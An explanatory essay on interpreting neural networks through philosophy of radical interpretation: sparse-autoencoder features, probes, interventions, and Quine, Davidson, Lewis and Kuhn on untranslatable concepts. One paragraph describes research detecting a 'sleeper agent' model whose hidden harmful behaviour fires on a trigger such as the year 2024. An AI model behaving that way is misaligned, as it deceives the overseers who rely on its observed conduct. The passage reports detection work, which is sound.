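# Can an AI model be too alien to interpret, or does charity always find meaning?

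## What would make a model alien

Interpretability research tries to work out what goes on inside trained neural networks, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers choose the training procedure but don't specify how the finished network should solve a task, so researchers have to find that out afterwards. Most of them look for where a network keeps track of human concepts, such as sentiment or whether a statement is true. Twentieth-century philosophers faced a similar problem when they asked how anyone could come to understand a wholly unknown language. Their best-known answer is the principle of charity, which says that an interpreter should read a system as mostly right and mostly rational. Neural networks are a hard case for this principle because, although they learn from human writing, they store what they learn in forms that no one designed, and researchers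 keep finding patterns they cannot label.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) examines features of Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google. Features are patterns in the model's internal numbers that an automatic method picks out as units. The paper concentrates on features that fire on more than a tenth of all words and word fragments, which is too often for any obvious label. Two of these in layer 12, numbers 7541 and 2009, point in nearly opposite directions, so they act as the two ends of a single line. In one document, one end fired on facts about casinos and the other on passages about looking for a buyer. In another document, the first end fired on healthcare and the second on a press conference, and no one has a word for what casinos and healthcare share that buyers and press conferences lack.

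The pair still affects what the model writes. Sun and colleagues gave the model texts to continue, pushed its internal numbers toward one end or the other, and had a language model compare each continuation with passages on which each end had fired. The comparison was "unclear" 4.3% of the time with passages from the same document and 71.1% of the time with passages from other documents. Ten more pairs, among those that steered best, showed the same gap, with at most about 5% unclear within a document and between 53% and 80% across documents. So a push reliably brings up a topic, but which topic depends on the document.

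The pair could be an unfamiliar code, an unfamiliar concept, an untranslatable concept or no concept at all. Telling these apart requires knowing what researchers can measure.

### Activations, features and the tools for finding them

A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the list of numbers the network holds at one point in this process, such as after layer 12 has processed the word "casino". Researchers can record every activation and read every fixed parameter of the network. A neuroscientist would envy such data, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), but the numbers alone don't explain how the model works.

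A feature is a pattern in a network's activations, often a direction, that a method identifies as one unit of what the network represents. A direction is a fixed set of proportions among the numbers in an activation. For example, if a network raises the third number by two and lowers the ninth by one whenever a text mentions Paris, that combination is a direction. For an activation h and a direction f of length one, the product f·h measures how strongly the feature is present. Researchers turned to directions because single numbers often respond to several unrelated things. This may happen because networks represent more features than they have numbers, a hypothesis called superposition.

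Researchers use the word "feature" loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds that they apply it to neurons, directions and parts of circuits, and attributes this to real disagreement about the right unit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out a more troublesome ambiguity. The word sometimes means a pattern inside the network and sometimes the thing outside it that the pattern is about, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers avoid this confusion by distinguishing content, what a state or sentence is about, from the physical or numerical form that carries it.

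A definition of "feature" can also settle the question by accident. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept that a network may use concepts with no natural human description. But they use "feature" for representations that correspond to a human-interpretable concept. By that definition, the pair in Gemma would not qualify until somebody had interpreted it. The wider definition, which covers whatever a method picks out as a unit, leaves open whether there is anything to interpret.

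Probes are one of the main tools for reading a network's activations without changing them. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property the researcher has chosen. The researcher collects examples with and without the property and checks whether the classifier can tell them apart from their activations. High accuracy shows that the information is available at that point in the network, but not that the network uses it, since activations can carry information from earlier processing that no later step uses.

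A sparse autoencoder needs no labels in advance. It is a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few features drawn from a large learned list:

h ≈ z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + zₙfₙ

Here almost all the strengths z are zero for any given input. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction of h and penalises the use of many features at once. The lists of features are long (Sun and colleagues trained versions with 16,384 and 32,768 entries). Features get their labels after training, typically from a person or another model that looks over the texts on which each one fires.

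An intervention is a deliberate change to an activation, made by adding, removing or swapping a pattern, to see what the model then does. To remove a direction f, a researcher replaces the activation h with h − (f·h)f and lets the network continue. If the output changes, the network was using something along that direction. An unchanged output is weaker evidence that it wasn't, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

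### Four things the pair could be

An unfamiliar code is a strange way of storing or computing content that people could state in their own terms. On this reading, the pair in Gemma tracks which of two topics the text is currently on. People already understand casinos, healthcare and the idea of a current topic, so only the model's way of tracking the topic is strange. Sun and colleagues lean toward this reading because the pushes brought up specific ideas from the document. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang and Chatterjee, 2026) makes a related distinction between features that carry fixed information, such as a fact, and "pointer-like" features associated with context-dependent operations.

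Finding the plain-language content by another route is evidence for a code. For example, a feature in layer 25 of Gemma fires on 16% of words and word fragments, so it is hard to interpret from its inputs. But of the 100 words and fragments it affects most in the model's output, 98 begin with the letter R.

An unfamiliar concept is a distinction the model uses that people don't yet have a concept for. The casino passages and the healthcare passages would then share a real property that nobody has noticed. Sun and colleagues could not rule this out. The test is whether a person who studies enough examples can start to predict where the feature will fire next. There is some precedent for people learning a model's concepts. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) cites work by Schut and colleagues, who extracted concepts new to human chess from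 AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. So the lack of a name for a concept today is only weak evidence that people couldn't learn it.

A concept is untranslatable if no expression in human language, however long, captures it adequately. Showing this takes much more than showing that a concept is unfamiliar. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call such cases "alien concepts" and distinguish them from machine concepts that people could learn with effort or a good explanation. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, imagine a feature that fires on a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule reads, and a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. "An expectation that turns out wrong" roughly fits all four.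 If adding a few clauses would make this description adequate, the concept is merely unfamiliar. It is untranslatable only if no possible addition would be enough, and no finite number of failed attempts can establish that. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, who insist that machines have concepts people lack, concede that a long and cumbersome description may be possible for any of them.

Pierucci and colleagues propose signs to look for: researchers should be able to find the structure repeatedly, interventions on it should have specific effects, and attempts to say what it means should stay weak or unstable even though the structure itself is stable. These are sensible criteria for identifying candidates, but a structure could meet them and still be translatable. A concept that nobody has learned yet would meet them, and a bookmark probably would too. The best label for the pair in Gemma changes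 from document to document while its effect on the output remains regular, yet "the current topic" may still be an adequate translation.

The remaining possibility is that the pattern has no content. It might be a by-product of training the sparse autoencoder, or a real signal that is not about anything, like the hum of a radio. Sun and colleagues tested the first explanation in layer 25. They removed all the directions covered by the very frequent features from the activations, then trained a new sparse autoencoder on what was left, and almost no frequent features appeared. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of rarer features, the frequent ones came back. This is good evidence that, at least in that layer, the frequent features reflect something already in the activations. The test does not show whether that signal is about anything.

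An effect on the output does not show that a direction is meaningful, since a large enough push in a random direction will also disturb a model's writing. Pierucci and colleagues therefore ask for matched random directions as a comparison. For the pair, the better argument is how specific the effect was. A meaningless disturbance might garble the text, but there is no reason to expect it to bring up casinos at one end and buyers at the other.

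### Saying what a state means and explaining how it works

Researchers use "interpretation" to mean either saying what a state means (its content) or explaining how a computation works, meaning which parts act on which, and in what order, to turn the input into the output. A list of every multiplication would not count as an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who separated a machine's physical workings from the algorithm it runs and the purpose the algorithm serves. People already know essentially all there is to know about the physical workings of neural networks, but not the algorithms they run.

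Researchers can read a model's state without knowing the mechanism behind it. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), whose experiment Barez and colleagues describe, worked with a "sleeper agent", a model with a hidden harmful behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as the year 2024. They recorded the model's activations on a question about whether it was doing something dangerous, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and used the difference between the averages as a direction. Position along that direction separated triggered from untriggered prompts with a score above 99%, where guessing would score 50%. This result does not show how the trigger produces the behaviour. It also does not show that the direction means "danger", because the researchers explain that the two kinds of prompt lie so far apart in the activations that many directions would separate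 them.

Sun and colleagues also found the reverse case in Gemma. The text that activates another pair of features in layer 25 suggests no label, and the word fragments the pair promotes are mostly junk. When they removed the pair, the model's predictions became more concentrated on a few next words. The effect shrank when they froze the step that rescales activations to a standard size. This suggests that the pair makes activations larger in directions that hardly influence the choice of word, so the rescaling shrinks everything else and the prediction spreads over more words.

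There is a fair explanation of how the pair works, but it doesn't settle whether the pair means "the next word is uncertain." The pair's strength rises and falls with the spread of the predictions, but a volume knob's position also rises and falls with loudness, and a knob is not about anything. Ayonrinde and Jaburi paraphrase three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding that would separate the two cases. A pattern of activation represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and the pattern can misrepresent, which means it can lead the model to treat an input as having the property when the input lacks it. A knob cannot misrepresent anything, and the removal experiment does not test whether the pair can.

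### The two theses

The dispute about alien models is about meaning, and one side holds that anything that represents at all can be interpreted. The philosopher Donald Davidson held a strong version of this thesis, that the idea of an untranslatable way of thinking makes no sense. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a related but more empirical thesis, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence within some class of complexity, which they leave undefined, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. The weak form replaces "everything" with "most". They offer both forms as conjectures, without arguing that either is true, and maintain that interpretability research can succeed only if at least the weak form holds.

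The opposing thesis is that a system can represent things in ways no interpreter like us could capture. Pierucci and colleagues come close to this thesis. Their central claim is that some of the distinctions a language model draws and relies on may match no concept that people have. They treat whether any trained model relies on such distinctions as an empirical question. Their wording could refer to concepts people lack now or to concepts people could never have, and only the latter would contradict Davidson.

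Both sides can accept that a model might use strange codes or concepts that people have yet to learn. They disagree about whether any concepts are untranslatable. Davidson's side has to say that every apparent example will turn out either to be learnable or not to be a concept.

Much therefore depends on what a structure must do to count as a representation. Pierucci and colleagues ask only that it track some regularity across contexts and play a reproducible part in the computation. Harding's condition about error is more demanding, because an interpreter who says a feature fired wrongly must have some idea of what firing correctly would be. Suppose a pattern tracks a regularity and influences the output, but no one can say what would count as a mistake. Pierucci and colleagues could count it as a representation without a translation, while someone who requires the possibility of error could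 reply that nobody has yet shown that it represents anything.

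## How meaning is worked out from scratch

An interpreter has to know what a speaker's words mean before she can judge that the speaker has made a mistake, but to work out what the words mean, she has to assume something about how often the speaker is mistaken. Philosophers who asked how anyone could understand an unknown language had to find a way to start despite this circularity, and they disagreed about what evidence an interpreter may use and which mistakes she should expect.

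### Starting from what people say

In his book *Word and Object* (1960), the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist trying to translate the language of a people no outsider has met, with no interpreter and no related language to help her. He called this task radical translation. She may use only the stimulation that reaches a speaker's senses, such as the pattern of light on the eyes, and the speaker's observable behaviour.

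Suppose a rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai" and the linguist notes down "rabbit" as a first guess. She can't get much further by listening, because someone who says "rabbit" might also have agreed to "animal" or "white", and she can find that out only by asking. So she says "Gavagai?" in many situations and records whether the speaker agrees. To do this, she has to recognise yes and no. If the answers she hears are "evet" and "yok", she can repeat people's own remarks back to them, and whichever answer she gets more often probably means "yes".

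She can then work out what Quine called the stimulus meaning of "Gavagai", which consists of the stimulations that would prompt a speaker to agree and those that would prompt him to disagree. Quine defined it by stimulations rather than rabbits because a convincing fake rabbit would prompt agreement too. If "Gavagai" and "rabbit" have roughly the same stimulus meaning, one translates the other. She can also test for some logical words. A word for "not", for example, turns short sentences that people accept into sentences they reject. For most of the language, though, she has to cut sentences into recurring pieces and guess which English words match them. Quine thought that rival sets of guesses could fit all the evidence equally well.

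Charity is a check on this work. If a translation has people accepting sentences of the form "p and not p", the linguist should blame the translation. In a thesis on the history of the principle, Siantonas (2023) compares this to David Hume's argument that a false report is always more likely than a real miracle. It is more likely that one linguist has misread a word than that a whole people constantly contradict themselves. The argument is weaker when the supposed error is more ordinary, so Quine's charity counts against attributing absurd beliefs to people much more than against attributing false ones.

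Donald Davidson gave charity a larger job in his paper "Radical Interpretation" (1973). He wanted a theory that gives, for every sentence of a language, the condition under which it is true. For German, one result would be:

"Es regnet" is true if and only if it is raining.

Such a theory, in the style of the logician Alfred Tarski, has a finite number of rules about words and how they combine. An interpreter can use these rules to derive a result like this one for each of the infinitely many sentences in the language.

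Davidson's interpreter starts with evidence about which sentences a speaker holds true, and in what circumstances. She can often tell that a speaker, Kurt, holds "Es regnet" true before she knows what it means. She assumes his remarks are sincere unless something, such as his listeners laughing, suggests otherwise. But Kurt holds the sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what he believes about the weather. If she knew either the meaning or the belief, she could work out the other, but she starts out knowing neither.

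Davidson solves this by holding belief fixed. The interpreter provisionally assumes that Kurt is right, as far as she can tell, as often as possible. If he holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining around him and not otherwise, she takes that as evidence that the sentence is true when it is raining. She begins with logical words, moves on to sentences that people accept or reject depending on their surroundings, and ends with sentences that people accept regardless of their surroundings.

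Once the interpreter has worked out some meanings, she can begin to attribute errors to speakers. Siantonas imagines a speaker who stands some way from a window on a cloudy day, sees condensation running down the glass and says "Es regnet". Kurt, who is right beside the window, objects. The interpreter can keep her reading of the sentence and conclude that the first speaker has a false belief.

Siantonas finds two arguments for charity in Davidson. One is that an interpreter has no reason to treat something as having beliefs unless it tends to be right. The other is that having any one belief requires having many related true ones. If someone says there is milk in the fridge but doesn't believe that fridges are cold, or that there is one in the house, we have reason to doubt that they mean fridge by "fridge".

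This second argument makes it hard to see how anyone could be wrong about nearly everything, but it doesn't determine how much a person has to get right about any one subject. Davidson required so much that he doubted whether anyone ever really believed that the earth is flat. Siantonas objects that people who lacked the evidence for a round earth had no particular reason to reject a flat one, and that Aristotle argued against named thinkers who held the view. Their mistake was understandable, and an interpreter who can't attribute it to them is requiring too many true beliefs.

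### Agreement, coherence and humanity

In 1959 the philosopher N. L. Wilson gave the name "principle of charity" to the rule that a name refers to whoever makes the most of the speaker's statements true. In his example, Charles makes five statements about someone he calls Caesar: that he conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, overused a Latin construction and married Boudica. Four of these are true of Julius Caesar and the fifth is true of another man, so Wilson picks Julius Caesar. This makes charity a matter of agreement, because an interpreter can count as true only what she believes.

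Charity as coherence requires the interpreter to attribute beliefs that fit together and make sense of what the person does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* treats coherence and correspondence (roughly, agreement with the facts) as separate principles. A consistent believer in a flat earth, for example, satisfies coherence but not correspondence.

Richard Grandy proposed a third rule, the principle of humanity, in 1973. He thought that the main purpose of translation is to predict what people will do, and that an interpreter's best model for this is herself. So she should attribute the beliefs she would have in the speaker's position, including mistaken ones. In Grandy's example, Paul arrives at a party, looks at a man drinking a martini and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." That man isn't a philosopher, but there is a philosopher with a martini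 out of sight in the garden. Paul's sentence would be true if it referred to the man in the garden, but Paul doesn't know that man exists, so he is plainly talking about the man in front of him and is mistaken.

The three rules can give different answers about a single word. Suppose a speaker says "bok" on ten occasions. Nine times there is a cat in front of her, and once, at dusk, there is a small dog. She is right nine times if "bok" means "cat", and all ten times if it means "cat, or small dog at dusk". An interpreter who simply maximises agreement has to choose the second reading, even though it is contrived. The interpreter could explain away any other mistake in the same way, by adding its circumstances to the meaning of the word.

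The principle of humanity favors translating the word as "cat". A small dog in poor light can look like a cat, so the tenth remark is a mistake anyone might make, whereas it is hard to see why anyone would want a word that covers both cats and small dogs seen at dusk.

Coherence doesn't favor either reading of these ten remarks, because neither makes the speaker contradict herself, but it begins to help when she says more. Suppose the interpreter is already confident that "vim" means "dog", and the speaker also holds "No vim is a bok" to be true. On the contrived reading, this sentence would mean that no dog is a cat or a small dog at dusk, which is absurd. Counting true sentences is less useful here, because each reading scores ten out of eleven. "Cat" makes nine of the ten remarks and the new sentence true, while the contrived reading makes all ten remarks true and the new sentence false.

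The interpreter can also run an experiment by shining a lamp on the dog while it is still dusk. If the speaker takes back "bok", she was probably mistaken about the animal. If she clearly sees that it is a dog and still calls it "bok", that is some evidence for the contrived reading.

Davidson's own position was less crude than the counting rule. According to Siantonas, he shifted within the 1973 paper from maximising agreement to optimising it, and allowed for mistakes that an interpreter can understand, so he could accept "cat" too. But he still began by assuming that a speaker's beliefs are true and then made exceptions, whereas Grandy began by asking what a person would think.

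Using herself as the model helps an interpreter understand other humans, but it can mislead her when the speaker isn't human. The principle of humanity favours the translation "cat" partly because people see badly at dusk and naturally sort animals by kind. An animal that hunted by silhouette might class small dogs at dusk with cats. The interpreter would then credit it with a human concept and an occasional mistake, when it had correctly applied an unfamiliar concept.

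### Starting from all the physical facts

David Lewis, another American philosopher, changed both the evidence and the question. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and nothing else about him. These facts include the forces on his body, the particles that make it up, his whole history and how he would have behaved in other circumstances. From them she has to work out Karl's beliefs and desires, as expressed both in her language and in his, and what his sentences mean. Lewis knew that nobody could do this, but he used the imagined interpreter to ask how the physical facts determine the facts about mind and meaning.

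His answer is a set of six constraints, which he takes from common sense about people. Under the rationalisation principle, Karl's beliefs and desires have to give him good reasons for what his body does. If his arm goes up, they have to make raising it a good idea. Lewis hoped to state this in terms of decision theory, where the value of an action a is its expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) · U(s)

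Here P(s | a) is how likely Karl thinks outcome s is if he does a, U(s) is how much he wants that outcome, and the sum covers every possible outcome. An interpretation passes if what Karl does has at least as high an expected utility as anything else he could have done.

Lewis's version of charity starts from the crude rule that Karl should share the interpreter's beliefs and desires, and then makes allowances for his life. Karl may have had misleading evidence. So Lewis asks for a single way of learning from evidence, L, and a single set of basic values, V, that would roughly account for both parties:

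L(our evidence) ≈ our beliefs, and L(Karl's evidence) ≈ Karl's beliefs

V(our beliefs) ≈ our desires, and V(Karl's beliefs) ≈ Karl's desires

This is called charity, but it is very close to the principle of humanity, because it attributes to Karl the errors that the interpreter would have made with his evidence. It treats "bok" the same way. On the tenth occasion the speaker saw a dim, cat-sized shape, and someone who learns from evidence as people do could easily conclude that it was a cat.

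The other four constraints concern language. Karl and the people he talks to should generally try to speak truly and expect the same of each other. The meanings of his sentences should follow from a finite and preferably simple set of rules, which also counts against "cat, or small dog at dusk". What he is disposed to say should normally show what he believes, unless he has a reason to deceive. And the interpreter should attribute the same beliefs to him whether she states them in his language or in hers.

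Lewis also preferred a different order. Davidson starts with the sentences a speaker holds true and works out belief and meaning together. Lewis thought this put too much weight on language, since people also show what they believe by what they do. He would first work out all of Karl's beliefs and desires from Karl's evidence and behaviour, treating speech as just more behaviour, and then work out what Karl's words mean. This order makes it possible to interpret something that has no language, which Davidson's method can't do because it starts from sentences.

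Lewis's setup has limits as a model for interpreting a machine. His interpreter knows about every particle in Karl's head, but the constraints draw only on Karl's evidence, his training and what he does or would do. They don't connect any particular state inside Karl with what it is about. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis conceded that he had stated the problem too individualistically. Asking about Karl alone would be right if he were a unique being. If others of Karl's kind also matter, an interpreter of a language model has to decide what the model's kind is. Candidates might include other copies of the model, other models and the people whose writing it learned from.

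### Starting from weights and activations

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, adapts Lewis's project to computers. The task, which he calls computational interpretation, is to work out what a system represents as true and what it aims at from the computational facts about it. For a neural network, these are its structure, weights (the fixed numbers that training produces), activations, inputs and outputs, and history, along with relevant facts about its surroundings. His long-term goal is "thought logging", a running record of these representations and aims. Lewis could only imagine knowing everything about Karl, but researchers can get close to full knowledge of a network's computations.

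Chalmers accepts that a network's psychology may differ greatly from a person's, which makes the principle of humanity an unreliable guide. He still expects at least one principle to apply to networks, which is that a system tends to do what it believes will get it what it wants. He thinks this is plausibly part of what it is to have beliefs and desires at all. The principle keeps the link between belief, desire and action that coherence requires, without assuming that a network makes the mistakes a person would.

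Lewis asks for Karl's beliefs to be expressed in Karl's language or the interpreter's. Chalmers is also open to attitudes that neither language can express, and suggests that researchers might need new notation to record them, perhaps imperfectly. So computational interpretation doesn't assume that everything a network represents can be translated.

### Information and use

Lewis's constraints don't provide a way to tell what an internal state is about. According to Chalmers, many theories of mental content rely on one or both of two tests. The information test counts a state as representing X if it correlates with X under the relevant conditions. Certain neurons represent edges, for example, because they fire when an edge at a certain angle is in view. The use test counts a state as representing X if it drives further processing and behaviour directed at X. Chalmers reports that the information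 test works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, while the use test does better with abstract concepts but often allows several answers.

The "bok" problem also arises for the information test. A state that was active for nine cats and one small dog at dusk would correlate better with the contrived category than with cats. One response is to count only the correlations that held while the system was learning and treat later exceptions as errors. That doesn't help if the dog was among the training examples.

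A real example is a feature that researchers found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with a sparse autoencoder. It responds especially to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, but other bridges can activate it too. It might represent the Golden Gate Bridge and sometimes activate in error, or it might represent a wider class of bridges and always activate correctly. When researchers amplified the feature, Claude's output kept returning to the Golden Gate Bridge in particular. Correlation alone would favour the wider reading, but this effect on the output favours the narrower one.

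Probes rely on the information that activations carry. In an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues that Chalmers describes, a network called Othello-GPT learned to play the board game Othello from lists of moves, without ever receiving a picture of the board. The researchers trained probes that could tell from its activations what was on each square, such as whether there was a black disc on e4. Training a probe is somewhat like charity as agreement, because the researcher labels each example according to the facts as she knows them, and training searches for the reading of the activations that matches her labels most often.

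A successful probe can still mislead in two ways, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains. The probe might recover the list of moves from the activations and compute the board from it, although the network never did. Or the network might track the board in one form while the probe reads it from another that the network doesn't use. Researchers keep probes very simple, often limiting them to weighted sums of the activations, which guards against the first problem but doesn't solve the second. According to *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025), this restriction keeps the results from being trivial.

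Interventions provide evidence about whether a model uses a representation, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) and *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) point out. Researchers changed Othello-GPT's activations so that a probe would read the disc on e4 as white instead of black, but left the list of moves unchanged. The network then predicted moves that suited a board with a white disc there. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes a version in which the researchers switched a disc from "yours" to "mine", and the predictions again matched the altered board. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* suggests applying the same method to grammar by editing a model's representation of "these" from plural to singular and checking whether "apple" becomes a likelier next word than "apples".

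The Othello result is persuasive because it combines the two methods. The probe links a pattern in the network's activations to a disc on a particular square, and the intervention shows that the network's moves depend on that pattern.

Evidence of use can also be too narrow on its own. Chalmers discusses causal tracing, a method that relies almost wholly on use. Researchers give a model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" and record its activations as it answers "Paris". They then scramble the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model loses the answer, and restore the original activations elsewhere piece by piece to see which ones bring "Paris" back. Apart from those just before the output, the activations that matter most tend to be in a middle layer. After researchers retrained that layer to produce "Rome", the model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, much as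 if its belief had changed. But when they gave it "Rome has a tower called", it did not answer "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed the tower was in Rome would probably make that connection, so the edit seems to have changed something narrower than a belief.

Othello is also an unusually easy case for both tests. Researchers know what is on every square, so they can label examples for a probe, and they can use the rules of the game to work out which moves should follow an intervention. Sun and colleagues had no word for what the puzzling pair of features in Gemma tracks, so they had no labels for a probe and no rule for predicting what each intervention should produce.

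## Davidson's argument against untranslatable concepts

An interpreter who can't translate a word may need more time, or the word may have no translation. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1974) argues that it makes no sense to say that a whole way of thinking has no translation. Davidson was arguing against conceptual relativists, who hold that people sort their experience using a system of categories, called a conceptual scheme, and that the beliefs of people with one scheme may have no counterparts in another.

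Davidson noticed that relativists tend to explain their examples rather well. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf claimed that the Native American language Hopi could not be lined up with English, but he used English to convey what Hopi sentences meant. The historian Thomas Kuhn held that scientists in different traditions "live in different worlds", but he described the older worlds in modern terms. Their success doesn't show much by itself, because anyone writing for English readers will choose examples that English can explain, so Davidson needed a general argument.

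Davidson starts from the premise that conceptual schemes go with languages, so two people have different schemes only if nobody can translate between their languages. He then considers total failure of translation, where no significant range of sentences in one language has a translation in the other, and partial failure, where only some sentences do.

### Total failure of translation

Suppose visitors from Pluto make noises at one another and nobody manages to translate them. Any evidence that the noises have no translation seems to be equally good evidence that they aren't language. Davidson found this argument tempting but wouldn't rely on it, because it comes close to making translatability part of the definition of a language. He thought it was true that nothing untranslatable is a language, but that this claim needed a proper argument.

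A third language doesn't help the relativist. Suppose people can translate Saturnian but not Plutonian, and the Saturnians report that they can translate Plutonian. People would know this only through their own translation of the report, and such a surprising report would be a reason to check that translation.

The relativist therefore needs a way to recognise a language without translating it. Davidson found two proposals in the relativists' writings. One is that a language organises the world (or experience), and the other is that it fits the world (or experience).

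Davidson answered the idea that a language organises the world by comparing it to organising a closet. Organising a closet means arranging the things in it, and someone told to organise the closet itself, but not the shoes and shirts, wouldn't know what to do. Similarly, a language that organises the world has to sort particular things. If it sorts rabbits and mountains, or experiences such as stubbing a toe, it picks out much the same things as English does, so a good deal of it should be translatable.

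In a concession that matters for neural networks, Davidson accepted that one language may have a word that no expression in another language matches, provided that the two languages are about the same objects. An interpreter can make sense of such a failure of translation because they have translated most of the language around it.

The second proposal is about whole theories, which fit experience when the evidence supports them. The evidence available today can support a false theory, so the relativist has to mean all possible evidence. But Davidson thought that fitting all possible evidence just means being true, so an alien scheme would be largely true but untranslatable.

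The last step is to ask whether anyone understands truth apart from translation. Davidson drew on a requirement that Tarski set for theories of truth, called Convention T. For every sentence s of a language L, a satisfactory theory has to yield a result of this form:

s is true in L if and only if p

If the theory is written in English, p is s itself or an English translation of s, as with "Es regnet". Davidson held that Convention T captures our best understanding of truth. Since the convention relies on translation, he saw little hope for a test that would identify a language as true but untranslatable.

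### Partial failure of translation

When part of a language does translate, an interpreter could try to use that part to show that the speakers' other concepts differ from hers. Davidson replies with an example about ketches and yawls, two-masted boats that differ in the position of the smaller mast. A friend watches a ketch sail past and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, or he may use the word "yawl" differently. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, he probably uses the word differently.

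An interpreter of a foreign language faces the same choice on a larger scale. If its speakers reject a sentence whose translation seems obviously true to her, she can say that they have a different concept or a different belief. Davidson argued that no general principle or evidence can force her to choose one over the other. Either way, she needs a background of agreement, which charity supplies, before she can say clearly what the difference is.

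*Untranslatable Languages* (Mantykoski 2006), a defence of Davidson, discusses a useful test case from the philosopher Wolfgang Künne. In it, everyone in a community is colour-blind, and their word "gred" applies to both red and green things. They accept as true a sentence that seems to mean "All gred things are the same colour." An interpreter could conclude that they are wrong about colour, or that their word for colour covers only differences they can see, in which case they are right but have a different concept.

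More evidence could still favour one reading. Mantykoski expects the community to change its mind after meeting people who are exceptionally good at finding strawberries. If its members then said that gred things come in two colours after all, they would seem to have been wrong before. Davidson could insist that their word for colour had changed its meaning, but this requires an extra assumption. He was right that nothing forces interpreters to choose one reading over the other, but they often have good reasons for such choices.

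Davidson also concluded too quickly that, because there is no clear line between having different concepts and having different beliefs, there is no solid distinction between them. A distinction can have clear cases even if its boundary is blurred. Everest is a mountain, although there is no clear line between hills and mountains.

Davidson held that an interpreter could never have grounds for judging other people's concepts or beliefs to be radically unlike her own. He didn't conclude from this that everyone shares one conceptual scheme. He argued that if it makes no sense to say that schemes differ, it makes no sense to say that they are the same, so he gave up the idea of a scheme altogether. His argument therefore gives no reason to predict that every neural network will contain human concepts.

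### What exists and what people could recognise

There might be untranslatable languages that nobody could ever recognise. Gäb (2018) defends this view in *Realismus und unübersetzbare Sprachen*. McGinn, in *On the Concept of a Conceptual Scheme*, allows that there may be many schemes, although people cannot form the idea of an alien one. Both views are compatible with Davidson's conclusion about what we could judge.

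The philosopher Thomas Nagel pressed this objection in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), accusing Davidson of a kind of idealism, the view that reality depends on minds. *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist* puts the thesis Nagel had in mind simply: nothing can exist unless someone who counts as "one of us" could conceive of it. To count, a person needs mental capacities neither far above nor far below Nagel's own.

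Nagel's counterexample starts with people who have a permanent mental age of nine and can't come to understand general relativity. He asks us to imagine a species for whom this is normal, in a world without anyone more capable. They could have a language similar enough to ours that we could translate it. If one of them suggested that some truths were beyond all of them, he would be right. But another could use Davidson's reasoning to reply that the suggestion made no sense. Nagel thought we are probably in the same position with some truths.

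The example is also a problem for Davidson's use of Convention T. The nine-year-olds could not write a theory of truth for the language of physics, because they would have nothing to put in place of p. But the sentences of physics could still be true. Convention T limits which theories speakers of a given language can state, and Davidson needs a further argument to show that this limits which languages there could be.

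Mantykoski's defence is a reply to a similar case from Timothy Williamson, whose superintelligent Martians are as far beyond people as people are beyond cats. They speak fluent English, but most of their own language is unintelligible to humans. Mantykoski answers that Martian is still translatable in principle, since the Martians could coin English words for their concepts. "Hausdorff space", a term from topology, is part of English even though many English speakers will never understand it. On this view, language requires rationality, which doesn't come in degrees as intelligence does. If the Martian system were as different from language as language is from what cats have, Mantykoski would say that it isn't a language and that Davidson's thesis doesn't apply to it.

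Both answers have problems. Mantykoski accepts that parts of this enlarged English would be as opaque to humans as Martian was. The nine-year-olds could likewise borrow the phrase "curved spacetime" and never understand it. Such a translation is little use to someone who wants to know what a system means. An expression that nobody understands doesn't capture a concept adequately, so the Martian concepts could still be untranslatable in the sense that matters here. Refusing to call the Martian system a language makes Davidson's thesis almost impossible to refute, and brings back the argument by definition that he wanted to avoid.

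### Learning a language without translating it

In "Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability" (1983), Kuhn answered Davidson by distinguishing translation from language learning. Translators express something in a language they already have. But people can also learn a new language directly, as children do, and then find that their first language has no equivalent for some of what they can now say. Kuhn concluded that learning a language does not show that anyone can translate it.

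Kuhn's main example was eighteenth-century chemistry. Chemists explained burning by the release of a substance they called phlogiston, and they spoke of "dephlogisticated air", which sometimes meant oxygen and sometimes meant air with extra oxygen. Kuhn argued that no modern phrase could replace such a term in every sentence. A historian has to learn the old terms together and teach them to readers. On this account, Kuhn's own descriptions of older science taught readers its language, so writing them in modern English did not contradict his theory.

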